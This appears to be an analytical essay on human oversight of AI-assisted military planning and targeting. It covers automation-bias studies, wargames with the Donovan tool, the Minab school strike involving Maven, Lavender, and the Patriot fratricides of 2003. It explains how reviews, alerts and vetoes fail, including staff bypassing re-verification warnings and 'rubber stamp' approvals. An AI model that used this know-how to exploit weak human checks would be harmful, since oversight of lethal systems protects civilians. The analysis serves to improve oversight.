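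The cadets switched in 8.5% of cases when the source was described as well tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. Whether the source was human or AI made little difference. In this respect they behaved as a headquarters would want, but it also means that a "tested" label influences decisions, so the staff should find out whether the testing covered anything like the present operation.

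*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, may report the largest military experiment to date. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a replica of a real AI targeting tool. Participants approved strikes more readily when a human officer recommended them than when the software did, especially if many civilians might die. The gap disappeared when the researchers gave more detail about the basis for the recommendation. Shereshevsky writes that they found no evidence of automation bias, and that claims about it in the legal literature often have no empirical support.

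That is a useful corrective, though he cautions that it is a single study. It also compares two sources of advice, so it would not reveal whether people approve advice too readily from both. The extra detail made people as willing to act on the software's advice as on an officer's, which is an improvement only if the software's advice was equally good. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) cites civilian research in which explanations failed to reduce over-reliance and sometimes increased it, because people took the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence.

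These results conflict less than they seem to. Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory and nothing to check it against, so they relied on the robot. In the easier rounds, the cadets had a guide to the aircraft that they could compare with the picture. A reviewer is in the cadets' position if they have the original image and know what to look for, but closer to the position of Holbrook's participants if they see only a label and a confidence score.

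Better software may also make reviewers worse at catching its errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If the share of a tool's options that are valid rises from 70% to 97%, a reviewer who used to find three faulty options in ten will find three in a hundred, and will need discipline to check the hundredth as carefully as the first.

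### Staffs and AI tools in wargames

These experiments tested individuals making one decision at a time. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe what happened when groups used an AI tool in two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025. The tool, Scale AI's Donovan, ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

In a game about the Pacific on 18 July, the organisers at first discouraged one team from using Donovan. As soon as they permitted it, the team asked it for solutions. Its plan looked sound but ignored resource limits, and the team took thirty minutes to realise this. Even then, one member answered the objection with "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf write that the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

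In the exercise on 1 July, Army strategists had to propose a US policy in response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than the first recommendation from Donovan, the AI tool they used, so they had not just copied it. But nobody mentioned Taiwan, which was also missing from Donovan's output. The lead facilitator noticed the omission at the end.

The exercise suggests that people and software can miss the same problem, and that people may then be reassured because the software did not flag it. It does not establish Wilcox and Metcalf's broader conclusion that such models cannot, by their nature, reason about situations without precedent. That conclusion rests on one omission by a 2024 model, a room full of trained officers missed the same thing, and current models are far more capable. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and there was no comparison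 team without the tool.

Planners should think about the problem before they consult the AI, see the model fail in training before they rely on it in operations, and stop to work without it if they no longer understand the plan. The officer who will be responsible for the consequences should brief the plan, because defending it aloud without the software's text on the screen will quickly show him how much of it he understands.

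### When the reviewers are in different places

Staff will more often review plans from separate locations. Scherrenburg writes in *Human Oversight in AI-Driven Defence* that NATO's Command and Control Centre of Excellence foresees distributed and dispersed headquarters. There seem to be no experiments on dispersed military staffs reviewing AI-written plans, so what follows relies on psychology and common office experience of how groups work.

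People who share a task tend to assume that someone else has done the tedious part. When six officers review a plan in a shared digital workspace, they can see that it has been open for two hours without objection. Each may take this as a sign that the others have looked at a photograph the plan relies on. If the officers were in the same room, one of them might notice that nobody had got up to fetch it.

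Dissent is also harder to voice on a video call. At a headquarters, a major can mention a doubt to the planner at the coffee machine. On a call with thirty people, she has to interrupt a general or type the doubt into the chat, where it stays on record under her name. She may reasonably decide that the point is too small for that, and by then the chat has usually moved on.

Everyone also reads the same machine-written summary, which makes their agreement much less informative. Suppose a plan contains one serious error, and each of five reviewers has an 80% chance of catching it. If they work independently from the original sources, all five will miss it in about one in 3,000 such plans. If they all rely on a summary that omits the error, all five will miss it every time, and the commander will be told that the reviewers agreed unanimously.

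The wording of that summary may also matter. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, a 2022 experiment on distributed teams, people distrusted a software agent most when it reported what it "thinks" a target is, rather than that it had marked the target. The researchers suggest that "thinks" may prompt people to ask why. A planning workspace could therefore present the software's findings as opinions until a person has confirmed them.

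Most of the repairs take little effort. The chief of staff can put one name beside each of the six checks, and the workspace can record whether that person opened the original source. Reviewers can write down their views before they see anyone else's, and the most junior can speak first. At least one reviewer should work from the raw material and never see the summary. People should also have a private line to the commander or the legal adviser for doubts they won't raise in front of thirty others. Approval by another software agent should never count as one of the reviews, however useful its comments are.

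### Remedies and what they cost

Every way of improving the review takes more time, requires more people or means missing opportunities. The table uses the earlier assumptions and adds two minutes for writing a reason.

| Remedy | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Independent second reviewer | Another 167 hours per thousand targets | Both reviewers share a source or a habit |
| Human plan first | About 16 minutes for three options, at the DASH-2 pace | People abandon their plan when the software disagrees |
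| Written reasons for approval | About 33 hours per thousand approvals | People paste in the software's reasons |
| Fewer options | None in time; three options instead of ten save 35 minutes | A better option lies further down the list |
| Slower tempo | Missed opportunities, perhaps friendly casualties | The staff fills the time with more targets |

The most obvious remedy is a second reviewer, who will probably catch a smaller share of the errors than the first did. The four out-of-date entries, of the twenty, that the first reviewer missed are likely to be the difficult ones. If the second reviewer catches only 40% of them, two or three still get through. If the second reviewer matched the first's 80%, fewer than one would get through on average.

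The second reviewer may also have learned the tool's mistakes. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, from 2023, reports three experiments in which people classified images with help from a biased AI. They kept making the same kind of error after the researchers took the AI away, and made it on ambiguous images too. An officer who has used Maven every day for a year is therefore a less independent reviewer than an equally competent officer who has not, even when he works without it.

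A group that makes its own plan first has something to compare with the software's, and doing so takes little effort. But this alone does not stop people from deferring to the software. Holbrook's participants committed to an answer before they heard from the robot, and most still gave it up when the robot disagreed. The Pacific team also started without Donovan. The group should write down its plan and the reasons for it, and anyone who later prefers the software's plan should have to say what new fact changed their mind.

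The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices* describes the pessimists' view that soldiers will take less care if they can blame a tool when things go wrong. An approver who must justify the choice of target and timing in two written sentences has less room to do that. But giving reasons can become a formality. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* warns that judgment becomes procedural when recommendations arrive faster than people can question them, and requiring written reasons will not change that for someone with two hundred approvals to get through.

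A more demanding check is to have reviewers answer questions about the plan. Ghosh and colleagues had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts for office writing tasks, some of which contained deliberate errors. One group first answered questions about the plan's assumptions, a second answered questions about what would happen if a step changed, a third answered both kinds, and a fourth answered none. The group asked only about assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and the group asked only what-if questions accepted it most often.

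That difference was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from the people who had no questions. In a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the questions about assumptions were associated with less accurate reviews than no questions. Participants found the what-if questions more helpful. It would therefore be rash to copy either set of questions into a military form. The participants were civilians reviewing documents, but the study is still a good reason for a headquarters to test its own checklist before relying on it, and to judge the checklist by the errors people catch rather than by whether they like it.

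The easiest way to help a commander compare options properly is to show fewer of them, and three is about the limit. The staff might choose the two that the software ranks highest, plus either the one that uses the least force or one drawn at random from the rest. Over a few weeks, the random picks show whether the software ranks good options too low.

A slower tempo helps with every part of the check, but it is also the measure commanders will resist most, sometimes rightly. If missiles are on their way, an extra ten minutes of review may lead to more deaths than it prevents. A strike on a depot that has stood in the same place for a year can wait until morning. The staff should therefore ask what harm a delay would do in each case, rather than review every plan at the pace of the most urgent one.

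A headquarters can find some of the time for this by sorting the targets. Suppose 100 of the thousand are near civilians. Two reviewers each spend twenty minutes on every one of those, and one reviewer spends five minutes on each of the other 900. This takes about 142 hours of reviewers' time, compared with 167 if every target gets ten minutes. But it works only if the targets are sorted correctly. If an old map shows a new clinic as an empty lot, the target beside it will get the five-minute review, so someone has to check a sample of those targets more thoroughly.

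### Using the software to challenge the commander

Planning software needs checking, but it can also improve a commander's judgment by producing objections to a plan. Human staffs defer to generals, and a captain who thinks the plan is bad may keep quiet to protect their career. Software has no such motive, can read every annex without tiring, and can produce a case against the commander's favourite option as readily as a case for it. In the British trial of planning agents, the tool that found overlooked interested parties prompted some of the best discussion. Ignoring a machine can also be fatal. Kahn and colleagues recall that the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting the ship's correct identification of it as civilian.

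Giving way to a tool's advice improves decisions if the tool is good. Suppose a person working alone would get 72 of 100 decisions right, as in Holbrook's laboratory, and switches in 58% of disagreements with the tool, whoever is right. If the tool's advice is no better than a coin toss, the person ends up right about 59 times, 13 fewer than alone. If the tool is right 95% of the time and its errors are independent of the person's, the figure is about 85, or 13 more than alone. Reviewers therefore need to know how often the tool is right on the kind of question and in the kind of place they are considering, and simply telling them to resist it is not enough.

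*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) discusses two designs that deliberately add some friction. A reflection machine questions a person's decision instead of making one. A defeater is information that undermines a recommendation, such as the fact that the only image behind it predates a ceasefire. Both aim at what the paper calls critical trust, and they would suit a planning group because they give the reviewer something to check.

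A model that missed something when it drafted the plan may well miss it again when asked to criticise the plan, as Donovan might have done with Taiwan. A language model can also produce five fluent objections to a good plan, and a tired commander may find them either paralysing or easy to dismiss. It would help to use a different supplier's model for the criticism, to give it the evidence and the commander's intent but not the first model's explanation, and to bring it in only after the human reviewers have written down their own doubts. Each objection should come with a source that a person can open. The staff can then count how many objections turned out to be right, and within a few weeks the commander will know whether the model's criticism is worth considering.

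## When human approval did not catch the error

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, American officers approved a strike on a building in the southern city of Minab. Their records listed it as part of a naval base, but it was a primary school with classes in session.

Minab is the best-known failure of human review in a campaign planned with AI. The Pentagon has not made its inquiry public, so much of the public account comes from officials who spoke anonymously to CNN, Bloomberg, the Los Angeles Times and other outlets. These officials may have had reasons to shift the blame.

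### From naval base to school

In 2013, satellite images showed a single compound belonging to the navy of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, an Iranian military force. By 2016, a fence separated one building from the rest. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, lists other changes: the watchtowers were gone, the walls were blue and pink, and there were three public entrances and a painted sports field. The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood less than 100 yards from the base. It had its own website and was active on social media, according to Air Force Times.

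In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official database the military uses to develop targets, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises the Los Angeles Times investigation. The note never reached commanders. Other people reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected its entry.

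The database, MIDB, had known weaknesses. It dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people entering changes by hand. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some of the target data was 10 or 20 years old. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies. Anyone planning a campaign with the database had good reason to expect some wrong entries, even without knowing which ones.

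The age of the imagery only partly explains the error. The New York Times reported that the pictures were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019, at least three years after the fence went up. If that date is right, the pictures already showed a separate building with its own entrances, but a reviewer needed an earlier picture to see that anything had changed. Albergotti similarly says that the human reviewers had little reason to doubt the entry unless they compared old and new images.

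The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had supplied the label. It had historically paid more attention to China, North Korea and Iran's missiles than to Iran's navy, according to The New York Times (2026). A low-priority entry is probably less likely to be up to date, but it looks the same as any other on a target list.

### The last chances to find the mistake

Officers at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used the DIA's label to create the coordinates for the strike. They had many other targets to prepare. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that officials had added hundreds of locations to lists of potential targets in the weeks before the attack.

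Three sources told CNN that the platform for developing targets displayed repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Common Dreams quotes CNN as saying that commanders "bypassed warnings", and adds that these had reached senior officials. If accurate, this is the most damaging fact in the case, because the check worked and people overrode it.

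It would help to know how many targets carried an alert. If most targets on a list compiled over decades had one, an officer could not have used the alerts to tell the school from hundreds of other old entries, and clearing them all might have delayed the war. That would make the decision easier to understand but would hardly excuse it, since the United States and Israel chose the day the war began.

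Target vetting is optional under US doctrine. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it remains unclear whether commanders ordered vetting for the school. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign. In a letter to the defence secretary, the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) described the school as being on "the lists of verified targets". Anyone reading such a list needs to know when the targets were verified.

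The routine recheck shortly before a strike was another chance to catch the error. According to Albergotti, a reviewer who spotted an anomaly would normally send the target for computer vision analysis, which can compare satellite images pixel by pixel. Nobody has established whether a reviewer did so here. Either way, the procedure had a weakness, because the tool best at finding changes was used only after a person had noticed something odd.

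Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the building, though they might have asked who was using it. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's investigation, attributes this to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. According to ProPublica, the Pentagon had been running an ambitious programme to reduce civilian harm only about a year earlier.

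The military also keeps no-strike lists of places its forces should not attack, such as schools and hospitals. A former Pentagon official told TribLIVE that people there knew the list was out of date, and that work to update it stopped after the cuts. Central Command's spokesman, Captain Tim Hawkins, denied reports that the command had only one person on this mission, but would not give details.

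The easiest check was an internet search. Spending two minutes looking up each of a thousand targets on a public map and in local business listings would have taken about 33 hours, or one working day for five people. This would not have caught every error, since many civilian buildings have no website, but the school had one.

### The strike and the deaths

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as was possible before the system existed. Bloomberg reported that Maven had cut work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes. The Pentagon has not said publicly who approved the strike on the school or how long that person spent on it.

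The missiles hit between about 10:00 and 10:45 a.m. Just Security describes three strikes. After the first, the principal reportedly moved the children into an interior prayer room and called parents to collect them, and the second missile hit that room. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted two cruise missiles. Investigators need to establish whether anyone reassessed the target between impacts. If the force launched all the missiles on a fixed schedule, one approval covered them all, and nobody had a chance to learn from the first strike.

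The UN mission reported 157 people killed, including 123 children. Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, identified the same number by name. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* reports that 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 34 adults, 26 of them school staff, were killed.

Other totals are higher. Just Security gives at least 165, and a separate UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 people had died, without presenting this as a final count. Iranian authorities gave at least 175, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026). Iranian state media later reported the deaths of 168 children and 14 teachers, 182 people in total. The safest minimum seems to be 157 because it is based on a list of names.

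### Old data, human error or Maven

American officials have mostly blamed people and old data. According to Just Security, officials called an AI error unlikely. Albergotti's sources said that the base would have been a "deliberate" target, which people select in advance from intelligence files, and that the military used AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets. Albergotti thinks AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it can take in far more public information than human analysts. The New York Times reported that investigators had examined whether AI was at fault. It also reported that Claude, the language model in Maven at the time, "does not directly create targets" but helps to identify points of interest.

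Bloomberg's sources, who were involved in the internal review, described a larger role for the software. They said that military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that Maven then recommended it as one of the sites to attack on the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the strike. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, and nothing Bloomberg reported contradicts that.

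In both accounts, the mistake began with an entry that people had failed to update, and a human approved the target. The accounts differ on whether Maven's recommendation made people less careful, an effect called automation bias. Investigators could largely settle this from the system's logs, if those record who opened the original intelligence and for how long. Interviews alone would be less reliable, since few officers will admit to approving a target because the software had listed it.

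Maven may also have contributed without introducing any error, by allowing the military to strike more targets. If the US could previously strike about 100 targets in a day, an old building on the edge of a naval base might not have made the first day's list. With the capacity to strike a thousand, the military could include targets much further down its files, which had probably received less attention. More strikes at the same error rate mean more mistakes, but it is a guess that this explains the strike on this particular building.

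Armed forces made this kind of mistake long before they had language models. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly after relying on an outdated map. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He said the targeting career field had withered during two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs.

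The reports support calling Minab a failure of human verification that AI-assisted planning probably made more dangerous, but they do not show that AI caused it. Just Security describes the danger well when it says that Maven may have "laundered" an old classification into the strike package by giving it an appearance of analytical confidence. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports a similar view from former officials, who said that the systems largely performed as programmed but the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Systems that perform as programmed can still be dangerous if they are programmed to produce as many targets as possible.

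### An inquiry without a published result

A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that it had hit the site of a school. President Trump initially blamed Iran, which does not have Tomahawk missiles. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, later testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

Battle damage assessment is the military's standard review of what a strike hit and what it achieved. Cohen reports for CNN, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that the first two stages were complete within a week and indicated that the US was responsible. Months later, leaders had still not ordered the third stage, a review of the intelligence. That stage would presumably have to explain the missed note and the ignored alerts, so other headquarters could learn the most from it.

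Lawmakers demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Representative Jason Crow asked for them again on 13 October. Two days later, Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to delay publication until after the November midterm elections. The Pentagon had not announced a release date by 23 October.

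The legal consequences depend partly on what the inquiry found. The UN mission saw reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Just Security considers the strike hard to reconcile with the duty of precaution, but argues that a mistake based on old data does not meet the intent requirement of the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court. It considers dereliction of duty under US military law a more realistic charge, because prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone meant to hit a school.

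Just Security also said that commanders were unlikely to be criminally responsible for the failure unless someone had specifically warned them about the wrong classification. However, CNN reported that general alerts about old intelligence were ignored. Such alerts are weaker evidence than a warning that this building was a school, but a commander who received them repeatedly can hardly claim to have had no reason to check.

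### What changed in Maven, and what did not

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the system since the strike. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg report of 22 September on what is new:

- Maven can reassess the intelligence behind a target and flag anomalies and inconsistencies.
- It can help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use.
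- Analysts get more open-source information about civilian activity near a target.
- Staff follow stronger procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

These changes address the right problem. A tool that compares every target with public maps and recent images does the repetitive searching that people skip when they have a thousand targets, so noticing a fence does not depend on a tired reviewer.

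However, Maven cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. If the software flags a building as doubtful and an analyst confirms that it is a school, somebody still has to change the official entry. Otherwise the next planner, perhaps using another tool, will still see it listed as a naval base. The Los Angeles Times investigation was largely about this failure to record what people had noticed where others would see it, which better software at the end of the process does not fix.

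More flags will not help if officers bypass them, as they reportedly did before Minab. Flags also take time to resolve. If Maven flags 200 of 1,000 targets and each flag takes half an hour, resolving them all requires 100 hours of staff time. A commander who wants to start the war in the morning will be tempted to treat the flags as advice. Holding back any flagged target until a named person has resolved the doubt would be safer, though some legitimate targets would escape.

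Another risk is that an approver will assume the software has thoroughly checked an unflagged target, when it may just have found no public information about it. The software could miss a village clinic that, unlike the school in Minab, has no website. Some defence officials and outside experts worry that wrong intelligence could still cause deadly errors. Central Command should test the new features on old entries it knows to be wrong before relying on them.

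Witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Human Rights Watch had called for a hearing after the first findings about Minab emerged in March. It wanted Congress to examine how the military distinguishes civilians from combatants, including any role AI plays.

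The witnesses' concern about speed is justified, but Minab only partly supports it. The entry had been wrong for about a decade. Another hour would have helped only if the approver had used it to look at the building. A check several years earlier could have removed the school from the list without slowing anyone down.

### The Chinese ship

During the same war, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report wrongly indicated that it was carrying components for nuclear weapons. An analyst had used AI in preparing the report and had misidentified the cargo, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), which relays a CNN story based on four anonymous sources. Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026) adds that the analyst used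 a chatbot to assess intelligence about the cargo.

Officials discovered the error shortly before the planned operation, when military planes were already in the air. One source told CNN that the incident "almost started a war". Some check therefore worked, but nobody has explained publicly which one. Other headquarters would want to copy it.

Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, says the case looks like a textbook example of automation bias. He may be right, but he acknowledges that outsiders don't know exactly how the analyst used the AI. The chatbot could have invented the finding, or the analyst could have given it a poor translation of the cargo list and received an answer that was sensible for that text. These two errors would need different remedies. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford University, told Keating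 that bad analysts have always failed to question where their data came from, and that AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of the source.

The seriousness of the claim was a visible sign that it needed checking. A report that could lead to a confrontation between two nuclear powers should be checked against the original documents before any aircraft takes off, whether a chatbot or a colonel wrote it. Human approval of the boarding could not replace that check, because the approver would have been deciding what to do about nuclear components that did not exist.

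### Lavender

Israel's Lavender system raises a different problem, because its users reportedly knew it made mistakes. The Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported in 2024 that, early in the Gaza war, personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" when the system identified suspected Hamas members. Keating cites the magazine's finding that Lavender was wrong as much as 10% of the time. One of the magazine's sources said he spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

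The Israeli army disputed this account. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence about members of armed groups, and said it was not a list of people whom forces could attack. The army also said analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it complied with international law and the army's own rules.

Both sides agree that a human check existed but dispute how people carried it out. The magazine relied on anonymous intelligence officers, who may not have been typical. The army's statement described its rules, which may differ from what officers did, so it does not refute the claim about 20-second approvals.

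If the magazine's account is accurate, checking that each target was a man could not have caught most of the errors. Suppose the system lists 1,000 people and 100 of them are not combatants. The check would remove any women but leave every civilian man on the list. Knowing that one name in ten might be wrong was enough to show that approval needed a test that could find those names.

### Early Maven use in Somalia and Syria

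Minab, the Chinese ship and Lavender are individual cases, and supporters of military AI can reply that it may prevent many other mistakes that nobody hears about. Airwars tried to look at a longer record in *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which examines US operations in Somalia, where the military introduced Maven's computer vision at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. It finds that civilian harm increased after the introduction, and finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm.

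This comparison over time is weak evidence that Maven caused the increase. The number of US strikes that used Maven is classified, so the study cannot properly compare strikes that used it with strikes that did not. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia, and the campaign then intensified. More strikes under looser rules would probably have killed more civilians even without Maven. Investigators may also have become better at recording deaths.

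The study is more useful against the opposite claim, that Maven made strikes more accurate. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), the version for The Intercept, challenges advocates who make this claim. They should be able to show results, and the Pentagon has the classified records that could settle the matter. It could compare assisted and unassisted strikes of the same kind, in the same period and under the same rules.

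The choice of Somalia was a warning sign. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told the journalist Katrina Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars such as Afghanistan. A theatre with fewer restrictions is convenient for trying new software, but it is probably a poor place to find out whether the software harms civilians.

Shabibi also recounts a case from Syria in which Maven's part is clearer. During the October 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat. He later told NPR that the three were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press.

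The commander's decision was the human check, and he had to make it during a raid. He could not tell who was inside a vehicle just by finding it, and most surveillance was trained on al-Baghdadi's compound, about 300 metres away. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. After an NPR investigation, it opened a second review but never released the results.

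## Writing the authorisation: limits, expiry and conditions for stopping

The commander at Barisha decided about one vehicle during the raid. A commander who sends out autonomous units has to decide before events happen, and may not be able to change the decision later. Unlike a human patrol, the units may carry on wherever the authorisation sets no limit.

### What the commander has to write down

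The settings in planning software shape the plan it proposes, whereas the authorisation limits what the units may do once they are moving. It should cover eight things:

- Purpose. The units may make no use of it, but the people supervising them need it to recognise when the mission has become pointless.
- Area. This includes height, and any route the units may take outside the boundary to get home.
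- Duration. Each unit needs the expiry time on its own clock. Some permissions may have to expire before the mission does.
- Permitted actions. Anything not on the list is forbidden.
- Forbidden objects and places, in terms the sensors can detect.
- Conditions for stopping. Examples are unreliable position data, too few working units, or the appearance of something the plan assumed was absent.
- Lost communications. The units need to know how long to wait, where to go, and which permissions lapse at once.
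- Revocation. Several people should be able to stop the mission, but only the approving officer or a superior should be able to restart it.

Expiry matters most for units out of radio contact, because an order revoking their permission may never reach them. A unit that turns back when its authorisation expires does not need to receive that order.

Limits can also conflict. If an aircraft must fly straight home when it loses its link, and must never fly over the town, it can't obey both limits when the town lies on the way home. Someone has to notice this beforehand.

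### Three ways to give permission

A commander can approve each action, let a system act unless someone vetoes the action in time, or authorise actions in advance within limits. If nobody responds, the system cannot act under the first option but can under the other two.

| Form | If nobody answers | Workable when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | The system waits | Decisions are few and can wait | People approve out of habit as the numbers rise |
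| Approval unless vetoed | The system acts | A supervisor has time to notice, understand and stop the action | Silence can mean agreement, inattention or a broken radio |
| Advance authorisation | The system acts within its limits | Events are too fast, or the units are out of contact, and conditions are predictable | Nobody reconsiders when conditions change |

*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) recommends that a person approve each action where there is plenty of time between decisions, as in planning a flight path. It suggests that leaving people out may be appropriate where regular communication is impossible. But the lack of a radio link only means that people must authorise actions in advance. If conditions are also unpredictable, it may be better not to send the units.

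The veto is the easiest of the three to get wrong. Suppose a system announces each action 20 seconds ahead, and a supervisor needs four seconds to notice the announcement, ten to understand it and three to stop the action, which leaves her three seconds to spare. If a second announcement comes five seconds after the first, she can't turn to it until eight seconds before the second action, and she needs at least 13 to understand and stop it. A headquarters that measures these times and finds the warning too short should treat the arrangement as an advance authorisation and tighten the limits. Otherwise the commander may sign loose limits, believing that somebody will catch the mistakes.

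### Air defence and the Patriot losses of 2003

Air defence crews have authorised automatic fire in advance for decades, because missiles can arrive too fast for people to consider each one. On US warships, part of the authorisation is in the captain's standing orders. *Battle Orders*, a Navy training presentation, recommends that these orders set out the engagement criteria, the pre-planned responses and how much latitude the officer on watch has to release weapons. Crews also enter rules, known as doctrine, into the combat system by hand to adjust and select its automatic reactions, according to *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a specification for Navy manuals. The authorisation is therefore split between written orders and system settings, and somebody has to make sure they match.

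The US Army's Patriot air and missile defence system fires in semi-automatic mode only if an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on the system, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are many more possible sources of confusion. Under early guidance, crews were not to use the automatic mode, but the Army came to rely on it after using it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991.

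In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted eight successes and one probable success. But Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. These made up 18% of the system's eleven engagements, although they were only two losses in about 41,000 coalition sorties. The board concluded that a largely automatic protocol, suited to heavy missile attacks, was a poor match for airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

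The first loss was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists several causes. The Tornado's identification system had a fault its crew didn't know about. The Patriot battery lacked one set of identification codes, and its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The software's criteria were very broad, covering anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and not just those Iraq was known to have.

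*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the US investigation found the crew had fired in perceived self-defence and within existing procedures. The authorisation was partly at fault because it let a battery with a poor view of the airspace use the same broad criteria as a fully connected one. A better authorisation would have reduced the battery's permission to fire until the missing equipment and codes arrived. Even a short delay might have saved the Tornado, since the British inquiry thought the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

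As a safeguard, commanders then had units put their launchers on standby, so the software could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. When radar interference produced a false missile track, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer meant only to prepare. But the batteries under him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor's seeker picked up a US Navy F-18.

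The standby order had turned a routine instruction into permission to fire, and the officer either didn't know that or forgot it under pressure. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unfair, and he has a point, though the officer was also responsible for knowing what his order would do. Whoever writes an authorisation should specify exactly which act gives permission, and make sure that act has no other purpose.

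The Air Force, which had operational control of these units, then withdrew their authority to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to get permission first, so in Hawley's view the decision took Patriot out of the fight. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that needed intercepting. A narrower rule, such as allowing automatic fire only at tracks that a second radar had confirmed, might have preserved some of the defence if the data links had been good enough.

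The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more oversight and control. Hawley is less hopeful about supervision, because people are bad at watching a reliable machine for hours and then stepping in within seconds. He writes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. US rules required "positive human control" of automated weapons, but nobody had clearly defined the term, and people would consider "a warm body" at the controls enough to meet the requirement. He still accepts near-autonomous operation against a mass missile attack, provided crews have learned from hard cases when to distrust the system.

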